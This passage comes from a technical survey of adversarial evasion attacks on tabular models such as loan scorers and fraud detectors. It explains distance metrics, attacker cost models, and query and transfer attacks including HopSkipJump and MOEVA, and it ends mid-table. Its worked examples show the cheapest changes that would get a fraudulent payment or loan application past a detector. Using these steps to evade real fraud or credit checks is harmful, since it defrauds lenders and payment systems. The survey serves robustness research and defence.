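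A fixed list of dependent features is also imprecise, because changing one feature may affect many others or none. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) instead measures how strongly the attribute to be changed is related to the rest. If the relation is weak, it changes only that attribute. Otherwise, it encodes the row in a compressed form, removes the information about the attribute from that code, and generates a row with the new value. The removal matters because earlier generators left traces of the old value in the code and then changed more features than necessary. The method aims for a row that is both natural and as close as possible to the original, but these aims conflict whenever a natural row requires changes elsewhere. Dahal and Kacker report that it produces more valid counterfactuals ("what if" versions of a row) than the methods they compare it with, but this result is not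 evidence about evasion, because a natural counterfactual need not fool a model.

### What a distance leaves out

Most attacks on tables limit distance in the hope that the altered rows will stay coherent. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of the 53 studies they reviewed used an $L_p$ norm, such as $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$, as an attack objective. Another 12 reported such distances without explaining what they meant for plausibility.

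The result depends first on how the researcher rescales the columns. Suppose incomes in a dataset run from zero to $1,000,000 with a standard deviation of $30,000, and loans run from $1,000 to $40,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000. In standard deviations, a $15,000 rise in income and a $4,000 cut in the loan are the same size, 0.5 each. If the researcher divides by the range instead, the income change is 0.015 and the loan change is 0.103, almost seven times as large. A single $1,000,000 income can cause this difference by widening the income range.

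Categories cause a different problem, because switching one adds more distance than any change to a single number. After one-hot encoding, a switch from "employed" to "unemployed" changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so its $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Moving a number scaled from 0 to 1 across its entire range gives a distance of only 1. An attack with a budget of 0.5 can therefore never change a category, while a budget that allows one switch also lets any single number go from its minimum to its maximum. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes this imbalance and demonstrates a related failure on the Adult dataset of personal incomes, where the fast gradient sign method, a one-step gradient attack, produced rows visibly outside the region of the genuine data.

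With $L_\infty$, a budget below 1 forbids every switch between categories, and a budget of 1 permits any change. All of these distances treat a switch from "employed" to "self-employed" the same as a switch from "employed" to "unemployed". Replacing each category with a whole number doesn't solve the problem. If three categories are coded alphabetically, "employed" is 0, "retired" is 1 and "unemployed" is 2, so losing a job counts as twice as large a change as retiring.

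Weights can make some columns count more than others, as Ballet and colleagues did for the loan officer who checks income first. Itzhakev and colleagues object that judging which features an expert would examine is subjective and impractical, since the expert would have to assess each row. They add that changing even a few features can make them inconsistent with the rest of the row. In their tests, an anomaly detector flagged rows from some transfer attacks even though the $L_2$ changes were very small.

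He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, conclude that no single distance is enough, and they list seven properties of an imperceptible attack. Two of them, immutable features and practical ranges, belong to validity. A third requires the attack to preserve the dependencies between features. The other four have these formulas:

| Property | Formula | What it measures |
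|---|---|---|
| Proximity | $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p$ for $p = 1, 2, \infty$ | the size of the change |
| Sparsity | the number of features with $x'_i \neq x_i$ | how many features changed |
| Deviation | $\sqrt{(x'-x)\,V^{-1}(x'-x)^{T}}$ | whether the features changed together in the usual way |
| Sensitivity | $\sum_i \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert / \sigma_i$ | changes to features that normally vary little |

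Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$, and $V$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Sensitivity is simply the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes, after rescaling each column to standard deviations. Deviation, known as the Mahalanobis distance, adds something new. Take two features in standard deviations, income and loan amount, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. For changes $a$ and $b$, the squared deviation is

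$$\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

Raising income and the loan by 0.5 each gives a deviation of 0.53. Raising income by 0.5 and lowering the loan by 0.5 gives 1.58, three times as much, although the $L_2$ distance is 0.71 in both cases. The measure thus penalises changes that go against the usual relation between the two.

Mahalanobis distance has limits as a test of coherence. The covariance matrix captures only linear relations, so it misses relations that hold only in part of a feature's range, such as a certain band of credit scores. The distance also depends only on the change to a row and ignores where the row ends up, so an already unusual row can become more unusual while the distance stays small. The one-hot columns of a categorical feature always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the researcher has to drop a column or use a substitute for the inverse.

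He and colleagues tested five attacks and found a trade-off between fooling the model and staying imperceptible. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, reports proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity alongside the success rate, so readers can see how much visible change accompanies an attack's success.

All four formulas need the original row, which a lender usually doesn't have. A clerk who reads a single application can only judge whether its values fit together, whereas He et al. show two versions of a patient's record side by side and remark how easily a human spots the difference. Distance from the original matters when an observer has earlier records to compare, as a bank does with a long-standing customer. It can also serve as a rough measure of the attacker's effort.

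Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, try to build plausibility into the distance itself. Their testing tool, AURORA, combines the $L_2$ distance for rescaled numbers with the Hamming distance for categories, which counts the one-hot columns that differ. A switch of category counts as 2. They then set a threshold for each dataset,

$$T = 2C + \sum_j \lvert \text{median}(X_j) \rvert,$$

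where $C$ is the number of categorical features and $X_j$ holds the genuine values of numerical feature $j$. A successful row within the threshold counts fully. If its distance exceeds $T$ by an amount $x$, its weight falls in a straight line to 0.1 at $x = T$, and beyond that it is $T / (20x - 10T)$. With $T = 10$, a row at distance 15 counts as 0.55 of a success and a row at distance 25 counts as 0.05.

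A gradual weight avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the threshold is very generous. The term $2C$ equals the distance of a row in which every category has changed, so such a row can still count fully. In wide tables, the medians can add more to the threshold than the numerical columns can add to the distance. If 100 numerical columns run from 0 to 1 and each has a median of 0.3, they add 30 to the threshold, but the largest $L_2$ distance they can produce is 10. Centring the columns on zero brings their medians near zero, so they add almost nothing. According to the paper's description, the penalty for broken one-hot categories applies only to rows already over the threshold.

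### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues would measure an adversarial change by its cost to the attacker instead of by distance. They point out that early work on evasion looked for the cheapest change that would fool a classifier, and that researchers largely switched from costs to mathematical distances once images became the main subject.

Their cost function $c(x, x')$ gives the price of turning row $x$ into row $x'$, and it is zero only if nothing changes. It can be in dollars, it can handle categories directly, and raising a feature can cost more than lowering it. Write $\mathcal{F}(x)$ for the rows that the attacker is able to produce. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ solves

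$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the output differs from the original label and 0 otherwise, so any affordable row that fools the model will do. This attacker spends as much on a $15 fraud as on a $2,000 one. To correct that, Kireev and colleagues introduce the gain $g(x')$, the money that a successful attack brings in, and define utility as gain minus cost:

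$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x').$$

A utility-bounded attacker attacks only if the utility is at least some margin $\tau$. If the attacker cannot change the gain, this condition becomes $c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau$, so each row has its own budget.

For payment fraud, they estimate that faking the device type costs $0.10, registering an e-mail address with another provider costs $0.20, and getting a different type of card on criminal markets costs $20. The payments below are invented.

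| Payment | Cheapest change that works | Cost | Utility | Attacker with a $10 budget | Attacker who wants $50 profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | card | $20.00 | −$5.00 | stops | stops |
| $40 | e-mail | $0.20 | $39.80 | attacks | stops |
| $2,000 | card | $20.00 | $1,980.00 | stops | attacks |

A bank that tested its detector only against the $10 budget would miss the attack that costs it $2,000. A $30 budget would include that attack, but also the $15 payment, on which the fraudster loses money.

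In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues describe an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y] \cdot \max\bigl(0,\ g(x') - c(x, x')\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

With a fixed gain, the most profitable successful row is the cheapest one. At a budget of $30, the profit-maximiser sends the $40 and $2,000 payments but drops the $15 one, because the cost would exceed the gain. A cost-bounded attacker with the same budget sends all three. Their success differs only in cases like the $15 payment, which may be why preliminary experiments with the profit-maximiser gave results only marginally different from the cost-bounded ones.

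Costs can behave quite unlike distances. In the home-loan data, some features are credit scores from outside agencies, on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant can raise such a score by piggybacking, which means paying someone with excellent credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to 1. The cost of going from $s$ to $s'$ is then

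$$c = \$10{,}000 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1 - s}{1 - s'}.$$

One deal is enough to go from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the agencies knows the real scoring formula.

Many of the other prices are also guesses: $100 to put a car in someone else's name temporarily, $1,000 for a fake diploma, and one dollar for each extra dollar of income. In the loan data, the gain is the full amount of credit, which fits a fraudster who never intends to repay. An ordinary borrower who exaggerates their income gains much less, because they have to repay the loan.

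A defender can use the lowest plausible costs instead of exact ones, because a model that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one with the same budget and higher costs. But Kireev and colleagues say their main limitation is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, costs, budget and gains. More work is needed on what happens when those estimates are wrong.

They also add up the costs of changing each feature and treat the mutable features as independent. They say they avoided features that depend on each other to make this reasonable, but some dependencies remain. One loan feature records whether an applicant's permanent and contact addresses are in different regions, and another records whether they are in different cities. Changing only the region feature costs $100 and can produce an applicant whose addresses are in different regions but the same city. The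 real price of changing several features also need not equal the sum of their separate costs, since one forged letter from an employer could change the occupation, type of employer and length of employment at once.

Kireev and colleagues suggest a way to account for coherence as a cost, which is to reduce the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection. Suppose a fraudster sends the $2,000 payment with a new card but keeps the old device and e-mail address, and this odd combination has a 30% chance of being stopped. The expected utility is $0.7 \times 2{,}000 - 20 = \$1{,}380$. Changing the device and e-mail address to match costs another $0.30. If that cuts the risk to 5%, the expected utility rises to $1,879.70. The coherent row is worth the extra $0.30 here because a person or a system checks for odd combinations.

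### When the correct answer changes

Research on images usually requires an adversarial input to keep its true class. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement for tables. They argue that similarity is badly defined there, since nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. The switch does, however, cost the attacker something. In their view, any change the attacker can make and afford is a threat, even a conspicuous one. They call the requirement counterproductive because a defender who studied only changes that preserve meaning would overlook some attacks that work.

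This is convincing for payment fraud, because a payment made with a stolen card is still fraud even if the attacker changes the phone, the e-mail address and the amount.

Loans are different, because some of the features affect whether the borrower repays. If a tester starts with an applicant who would repay, the search might change "employed" to "unemployed", the switch that Dyrmishi and colleagues warn about. If the model then rejects the application, a test that compares the output with the original label $y$ counts a successful attack, even if the rejection is correct. The test checks whether $f(x') \neq y$, where $x'$ is the altered case, but the model has made a mistake only if $f(x') \neq y'$, where $y'$ is the true class of $x'$. The two conditions are equivalent when the change does not affect the true class.

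A tester cannot tell from the altered row alone whether the true label has changed. Suppose two unemployed loan applicants would both default. One falsely writes "employed" on the form. The other finds a job, can now repay, and also writes "employed". The lender receives identical rows, but should approve only the applicant who found work. A tester therefore has to specify whether an attack falsifies the record or changes the facts. The price list of Kireev and colleagues includes both kinds of change without separating them. Putting a car in another person's name for a few weeks changes the record but doesn't improve the borrower's ability to repay, whereas a real rise in income might improve it.

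This matters a great deal for credit because the features applicants can change are also informative. When Kireev and colleagues blanked out all the mutable features in the home-loan data, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives about 50%. The drop doesn't prove that changing those features would change who repays, but it does make it unwise to assume that the true label always stays the same. If a lender trained a model on the altered employment row with its old label, the model would learn that losing a job makes no difference.

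Their argument therefore holds if the attacker submits false information or if the attacker's purpose determines the true class. It fails if the attacker actually changes something that affects the outcome, and a success rate based on the original label then overstates the model's errors.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only six of 53 studies tried to preserve the true class. Some avoid changing features closely tied to the class. Sheatsley and colleagues keep each feature within the range seen in rows of the original class, but this is a weak guarantee. If defaulters' incomes range from $10,000 to $200,000, an attack could raise a defaulter's income from $48,000 to $190,000, even though a defaulter whose income really rose that much would probably repay.

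Security researchers can sometimes check the true label of an altered program by running it to see whether it still does harm. Lenders can't run a similar test, because a loan dataset records whether the original applicant repaid, and nobody can observe what the altered applicant would have done.

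## Attacks that query the target model

A query attack has to find an allowed row that the model misclassifies, using only the outputs for the rows the attacker submits. If the attacker sees only labels, most queries reveal very little, because the label changes only at the decision boundary, which separates the rows the model approves from those it rejects. Label-only attacks therefore search mostly near this boundary. An attacker who sees scores can detect progress long before the label changes.

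The two-tree lender from the first section approves an application if the income is at least $50,000 and the loan is below $15,000, and it rejects all others. The applicant has an income of $48,000 and wants to borrow $12,000.

### Starting from a misclassified row

The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, developed for images, begins with an input that the model already misclassifies, however different it is from the original. It then works its way back:

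1. Draw random values for the features until the model misclassifies the result.
2. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged.
3. If the model still misclassifies the row, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new row if it is still misclassified, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the steps towards the original become negligible.

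The sideways step has length $\delta$ and the inward step has length $\varepsilon$, both as fractions of the current distance to the original. The attack adjusts both as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, and the attack reduces $\delta$. If too many inward steps fail, it reduces $\varepsilon$.

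The boundary attack needs no surrogate model or training data. On a network that reads handwritten digits, it reached a median squared change of 0.0036 per pixel, compared with 0.0022 for the best gradient attack in the test and 0.0043 for DeepFool, both of which had full access to the model. But the boundary attack needs many queries, partly because the attacker learns nothing from a failed step except that it must go back.

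Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of the failures. Their attack also starts from a misclassified input, and each round has four steps:

1. Use binary search between the misclassified row and the original to get close to the boundary.
2. Submit a batch of small random changes to the row found there, and record the labels.
3. Combine the labels into an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary into the misclassified region.
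4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the new row.

The binary search at the start of the next round pulls the row back towards the original. Suppose the lender approves an income of $90,000 with a loan of $5,000. The search tests an income of $69,000 with a loan of $8,500, which is halfway to the original row. The lender approves it, so the search halves the remaining gap again. After seven queries the income is down to $50,297 and the loan is up to $11,617, and the lender still approves.

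### Estimating a direction from labels

Write $\phi(x') = 1$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $\phi(x') = -1$ if it does not. At a row $x_t$ near the boundary, the attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, each of length 1, and tests the row a short distance $\delta$ away in each direction. (Here $\delta$ is a fixed length, not a fraction as in the boundary attack.) The estimate is

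$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

Directions that lead to a misclassification are added and the others are subtracted, so both kinds of label contribute. For example, an attack could send four probes around the row above, with income and loan amount measured in standard deviations.

| Direction (income, loan) | Label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | approve | (1, 0) |
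| (0.6, 0.8) | approve | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | reject | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | reject | (0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (0.75, 0.25). It points mainly towards a higher income, which is correct, but also towards a larger loan, which makes no difference here. The loan component is due to chance and averages out with more probes, leaving only income.

Binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. It stops slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the probes tend to return 1, and this adds noise. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average label $\bar\phi$ first:

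$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \bigl(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\bigr)\,u_b.$$

In the four-probe example the average label is zero, so the direction stays the same.

The attack starts with 100 probes and increases the batch size in proportion to the square root of the round number, so that later estimates are more precise. The probe length is the previous row's distance from the original divided by the number of features. The first step length tried is the current distance divided by the square root of the round number.

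If a standard deviation is $30,000 for income and $8,000 for loans, the first step in the loan example raises the income by about $2,700. The next binary search, from that point back to the original, ends near an income of $50,000 again, but the loan is now $153 below its original value instead of $383. Each round shrinks this unnecessary change but never completely removes it. The attack reduces the $L_2$ distance well, but it has no step that restores a single feature to its original value.

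On small colour photographs, HopSkipJump was much more efficient than the boundary attack. After 1,000 queries, its median $L_2$ distance was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the boundary attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were closer, at 0.13 and 0.27 respectively.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for very short probes, the expected estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient. The proof assumes that the model's score changes smoothly and has a non-zero slope at the boundary. Neither assumption holds for trees, whose scores are flat between thresholds. But the estimator uses only which side of the threshold each probe lands on, so a tree's lack of gradients does not prevent the attack, as the loan example shows.

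### Rounding, categories and rules

Rounding is a more serious problem. Suppose the lender offers terms of 36 and 60 months, and the standard deviation of the term is 10 months. If a row has seven features and is one standard deviation from the original, the probe length is 1/7 of a standard deviation, so a probe changes the term by at most 1.4 months. The attacker has to submit a term the lender offers, so every probe from a 36-month term rounds back to 36. The labels contain no information about the term, and its part of the estimate is noise. If a 60-month term would win approval, the attacker cannot discover this from these probes.

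The same happens with employment status after one-hot encoding. A short probe changes the 1 for "employed" to 0.9 or 1.1, which still rounds to "employed". But the category can change during the binary search. If the starting row has "retired" and the original has "employed", the rounded value switches halfway between them. When the switch also changes the prediction, the search settles at this halfway point. The label of each probe then depends on whether it crosses that point, so the estimated direction reflects the rounding as much as the model.

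Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Boundary on the Table* that HopSkipJump needs careful adaptation before it can handle categorical features. A sensible adaptation would test each alternative category directly, using one query for each, and use HopSkipJump's gradient estimator only for the numerical features.

Exact relations between columns also cause trouble in the binary search. Suppose one valid application is for $12,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, and another is for $4,000 over 60 months at the same rate. The row halfway between them has a loan of $8,000 over 48 months and an instalment of about $244, but the correct instalment for those terms is $211. An attacker who knows the formula can recompute the instalment before each query, as described in the section on validity. Linear inequalities are safer. If the hostname is no longer than the URL in both rows, the same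 is true in any mixture of them, at least before rounding.

### MOEVA: a genetic search with scores

With score access, the attacker can start from the original row, which is already valid, and watch the score as it changes. MOEVA, the genetic search in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, works this way. It minimises three quantities at once:

$$g_1(x') = h(x'), \qquad g_2(x') = \lVert x' - x \rVert_p, \qquad g_3(x') = \text{total rule penalty of } x'.$$

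Here $h$ is the predicted probability of the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as "will default". Only $g_1$ requires a query, because the attacker can calculate the distance and the penalties without the model. A row counts as a success if $h$ is below the model's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

The search begins with a population of identical copies of the original. In preliminary experiments this worked better than random rows, since the copies satisfy all the rules. Each generation then goes through three steps:

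1. Crossover: pick pairs of parents, and build each child from one stretch of columns from one parent and the remaining columns from the other.
2. Mutation: randomly change some mutable features of the child, keeping each within its range.
3. Survival: evaluate parents and children on the three quantities and decide which to keep.

Crossover helps satisfy the rules because a child inherits whole groups of values. If the loan amount, term, rate and instalment all come from the same parent, they still match.

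The survival step compares rows by dominance, so the attacker doesn't have to decide how many dollars of rule violation are worth one point of probability. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. The following candidates, with invented probabilities, illustrate this.

| Candidate | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
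| The original | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan of $10,000, old instalment | 0.48 | 0.25 | 66.43 |
| Loan of $10,000, correct instalment | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Income of $60,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0 |

The third candidate dominates the fourth, which is farther from the original and has a higher probability of default. No candidate dominates any of the first three, so the search adds them to the next generation first. The second candidate is invalid but survives because it has the lowest probability of default, and a later child may combine its changes with a correct instalment. If the non-dominated candidates don't fill the population, the search adds others, chosen for variety.

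Against a neural network trained on Lending Club data, MOEVA found valid, misclassified rows within the budget for 97.5% of the attacked applications. CPGD, the gradient attack with rule penalties, succeeded on 9.9%, even with full access to the network. On the botnet data, MOEVA's success rate was 100% and CPGD's was zero. The many penalties for the botnet data have conflicting gradients, which hinders CPGD. MOEVA avoids this problem because its genetic search needs no gradient.

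Random forests were harder to fool. MOEVA succeeded on 41.5% of rows in the Lending Club data, 39.3% in malware, 31.9% in phishing and 5.4% in botnet traffic. These rates depend heavily on how much the attack is allowed to change each row. For the loans, the limit was an $L_2$ distance of 0.2, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. That limit rules out changing even one category, although a real applicant could do so by ticking a different box.

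The success rate also depends on how long the search runs. Against the botnet network, MOEVA succeeded on 12.9% of rows after 100 generations, 99.5% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 would have thought the network fairly robust. On the loan data, 50 generations were enough to succeed on 95.5% of rows.

### Searching a graph of priced changes

MOEVA's distance does not include the cost of a change. The attack by Kireev and colleagues accounts for cost by searching a graph whose nodes are versions of the row and whose edges are changes the attacker can make. Each edge is weighted by the cost of its change under the cost model from the previous section, and the total cost of an attack is the sum along its path. Kulynych and colleagues had proposed such a graph in 2018.

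Suppose a fraud detector blocks any payment that scores 0.5 or more, and a fraudster's payment scores 0.70. The scores are again invented, but the prices come from Kireev and colleagues.

| Version of the payment | Total cost | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| New device | $0.10 | 0.66 |
| New e-mail address | $0.20 | 0.58 |
| New device and e-mail address | $0.30 | 0.48 |
| New card | $20.00 | 0.40 |

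An attacker with label access can try the versions in order of total cost and stop at the first that gets through. This takes three queries and finds the cheapest version that works, because every cheaper one has failed. The search becomes impractical for larger tables, since ten features with five alternatives each give about 60 million versions. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* criticises the 2018 method for requiring too much computation.

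If the model returns scores, the attacker can use a greedy search, as Kireev and colleagues do. At each node, the attacker compares the available changes by how much they improve the score per dollar. The figure is 0.60 for the e-mail address, 0.40 for the device and 0.015 for the card, so the attacker changes the e-mail address first and then the device. In this small example, the greedy search needs more queries than the exhaustive search, but with ten features and five alternatives for each, it tests only 50 changes per step. However, it does not guarantee the lowest price. If changing the e-mail address and device had lowered the score only to 0.52, the attacker would have bought the card as well and spent $20.30, although the card alone was enough.

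A graph suits categorical features well because every edge leads from one actual category to another, so no value needs rounding. For numerical features, the attacker has to choose a limited set of values to try.

### Two label attacks on four tree models

Itzhakev and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of query attacks on trees. They used three datasets, and a domain expert decided which features an attacker could change.

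| Dataset | What a row describes | Rows | Features | Mutable | Attacked rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | a Twitter user, hateful or not | 4,971 | 115 | 109 | 182 |
| ICU | an intensive-care patient, who died or survived | 83,978 | 74 | 45 | 1,000 |
| VideoTQ | a video transmission, in high or low resolution | 54,825 | 23 | 9 | 1,000 |

The first two datasets are public, and the third belongs to RADCOM, a company that monitors networks for telecom operators. Four target models were trained on each dataset: a random forest and three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and GradientBoost). Accuracy was roughly 90% on the Twitter data, just under 80% on the intensive-care data and 98% or more on the video data.

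They ran seven attacks. Two were query attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, with the repairs for ranges, immutable features and dependent features described in the previous section. The other five were transfer attacks that used a neural network as the surrogate and differed in how they chose which features to change. One chose at random, and the other four each used importance rankings from a different tree model.

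The query attackers had unlimited queries, and the transfer attackers had one. Both groups knew all the features and had similar data for the surrogate, but did not know the target model's type, parameters or training data. Officially, every query returned a confidence score, but both query attacks use only the label, so their results also apply to an attacker who sees only labels.

Itzhakev and colleagues set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing. They balanced the two classes in the remaining data by copying records of the rarer class, then divided the balanced data between the target and the surrogate. Copies of the same hateful user can therefore appear in both halves, which makes the surrogate's data more similar to the target's than the threat model suggests. This affects the transfer attacks but not the query attacks.

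The attacks used only test rows that both the target and the surrogate classified correctly, which were 85% of the Twitter rows, 69% of the intensive-care rows and 91% of the video rows. The sample drawn from these had equal numbers from each class, so half of the attacks tried to cause a misclassification that few attackers would want, such as making a harmless Twitter user look hateful.

The query attacks gave these results, where each range covers the four target models.

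| Dataset | Boundary: success | HopSkipJump: success | Boundary: queries per row | HopSkipJump: queries per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 275–310 | about 120,000 |
| ICU | 98.6–99.9% | 97.9–99.2% | 902–3,532 | 119,000–122,000 |
| VideoTQ | 65.9–82.6% | 50.0–67.9% | 57,600–60,200 | 16,300–118,400 |

The study sets no maximum distance for a success, which makes the near-perfect rates on the first two datasets less impressive. Both attacks start from a misclassified row, so without a distance limit they succeed as soon as they find one. The remaining steps only make the change smaller. On the Twitter data, the attacker can change 109 of 115 features, so finding a starting row is easy. MOEVA's much lower rates on random forests come from different data, but they also count only rows that stay within a distance budget and satisfy the relation rules.

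The video data are a harder test because 14 of the 23 features are fixed, so some transmissions may have no misclassified version. But some of the failures are due to the attacks themselves. Against the random forest, HopSkipJump succeeded on 50.0% of rows and the boundary attack on 65.9% of the same rows, so HopSkipJump failed on at least some rows that had an adversarial version. HopSkipJump may have fooled the model on every row of one class and none of the other, which would give exactly 50.0% on a balanced set, but the study doesn't report the success rates by class needed to check this.

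On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed about 103 features per row, while the transfer attacks changed about seven. The loan example suggests that this is because a random start replaces nearly every mutable value, and moving back towards the original shrinks all the changes together without undoing any. An attacker could add a final pass that restores features one at a time, keeping each original value if the label stays wrong. This would take about 103 more queries, a large increase for the boundary attack but a tiny one for HopSkipJump. Anomaly detectors flagged most of the boundary attack's rows, as the section on detection explains.

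### Why one attack took 300 queries and the other 120,000

The query counts on the Twitter data seem to contradict the results on images, where HopSkipJump was the more efficient attack. Most of the difference probably comes from the settings. Itzhakev and colleagues ran HopSkipJump for 50 rounds with an initial setting of 500 evaluations. If this is the size of the first batch of probes, the batches alone use

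$$500 \sum_{t=1}^{50} \sqrt{t} \approx 119{,}500$$

queries, which is nearly the whole count. Binary searches and trial steps can account for the remaining 700 or so. With Chen and colleagues' initial batch of 100, the same 50 rounds would need about 24,000. The figure of 120,000 therefore says how long the attack ran, and an acceptable row may have turned up much earlier.

The boundary attack's low query count may have the opposite cause. The study lists an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and an adaptation step of 1. In Brendel and colleagues' definition, an inward step with $\varepsilon = 1$ goes all the way to the original row, which the model classifies correctly. If the adaptation step is the factor that multiplies the step lengths, a value of 1 never shortens them. Under this reading, every inward step fails and the attack returns something close to its random start. This would explain why it needed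 only 300 queries, changed so many features and generally produced larger $L_2$ distances than the transfer attacks. The settings may mean something else in the software the study used, but either way the low count is weak evidence that the boundary attack is efficient on tables.

A query count should be reported with the distance between the original and adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues report the median distance after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so a reader can see how it changes with more queries. The same comparison can be made for tabular data, using the number of changed features or the cost of the changes instead of the $L_2$ distance.

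### Rate limits, fees and suspicious repetition

Rate limits affect the two query counts very differently. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 300 queries take ten seconds and 120,000 take 67 minutes, so the limit would deter few attackers. With a limit of ten queries a day, 300 queries take a month and 120,000 take almost 33 years. At an assumed price of one cent per query, an adversarial row costs $3 with the first count and $1,200 with the second, so a fraudster would pay for the second only if the row was worth more than $1,200.

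The pattern of queries can also reveal the attacker. Chen and colleagues point out that a system may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. HopSkipJump is particularly vulnerable to this kind of detection because each batch contains hundreds of near-copies of a single row. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, but would then have to pay for those accounts.

In many tabular systems, a query is also a real action. A lender's model scores an application when someone applies for a loan, and a fraud detector scores a payment when someone tries to pay. If the lender approves the crude starting row with an income of $90,000, a dishonest applicant can take the money and has no reason to submit another thousand applications to make the false income smaller. Moving the row back toward the original is worthwhile only if a smaller change is cheaper or less likely to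 attract attention, and if the attacker can test rows without consequences. An online quote form that gives instant answers would allow such testing, as would a copy of the fraud detector sold to many banks.

These limits are a reason to look for attacks that need fewer queries, and Kazoom and colleagues claim to have one for tabular data. It requires only labels and ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The attack changes the most influential features first, uses bisection to find the decision boundary, and then moves features back towards their original values one at a time. They report success rates of 95% to 100% on five datasets, against models ranging from logistic regression to transformers, in about three to ten iterations per row.

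The paper reports iterations rather than query counts, and the two are not equivalent. Its own analysis allows several queries per feature for the last stage alone. Ranking the features also takes queries, because SHAP values compare the model's predictions across many combinations of features. A row with 15 features has 32,768 possible combinations. Practical methods sample far fewer, but an outsider would still have to query the model for each of those predictions, and the reported iterations do not include these queries.

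Two of the five datasets, one of final positions in noughts and crosses and one of weights on a balance, are also poor tests of evasion. In both, the features completely determine the correct answer, so changing them can change that answer, and the test can count a correct new prediction as a successful attack. The result on credit-card approvals, about 96% to 100%, is more relevant. However, the attack used all ten permitted iterations on average against most models on that dataset, which gives little sign that it is quick.

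A successful search with an unlimited budget shows that an adversarial row exists, but not that an outsider would find it. A failed search proves even less, because a longer one may succeed, as MOEVA did on the botnet network when run for 500 generations instead of 100.

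## Attacks prepared on a surrogate model

A query attacker pays for every failed attempt. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes those attempts on a surrogate model and sends the target only the finished row:

1. Collect rows that resemble the target's training data, labelled with either real outcomes or the target's own outputs.
2. Train a surrogate on these rows, usually a neural network, because a network has gradients.
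3. Attack the surrogate with full access until it misclassifies the altered row.
4. Submit that row to the target.

The training labels determine what the surrogate learns. An attacker can use real outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid, without querying the target, but a surrogate trained on them learns the general task and misses behavior specific to the target. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs learns to imitate the target, but this requires one query per training row. Scores are better labels than classes because they distinguish an application that was close to approval, at 0.49, from one that was far from it, at 0.05, when both get "reject".

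This method also works on tree models, because the attacker takes the gradients from the surrogate and needs none from the target.

### Why one row can fool both models

Models trained for the same task often rely on the same relations between features and outcomes. If higher earners repay more often in both datasets, the lender's model and the surrogate will probably both raise the score with income, so a false income can fool both. Many tabular tasks also have only two classes, which helps the attacker. There is only one wrong answer, so a target that misclassifies the altered row makes the same error as the surrogate.

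The two models rarely have the same decision boundary, though. The two-tree lender approves applications with an income of at least $50,000 and a loan below $15,000. Suppose the attacker's surrogate approves whenever

$$s = 0.2\,(I - 49) - 0.1\,(L - 12)$$

is positive, where $I$ is the income and $L$ the loan, both in thousands of dollars. The original application, with an income of $48,000 and a loan of $12,000, has $s = -0.2$. Each of these altered versions fools the surrogate, but only one fools the lender.

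| Income | Loan | $s$ | Surrogate | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
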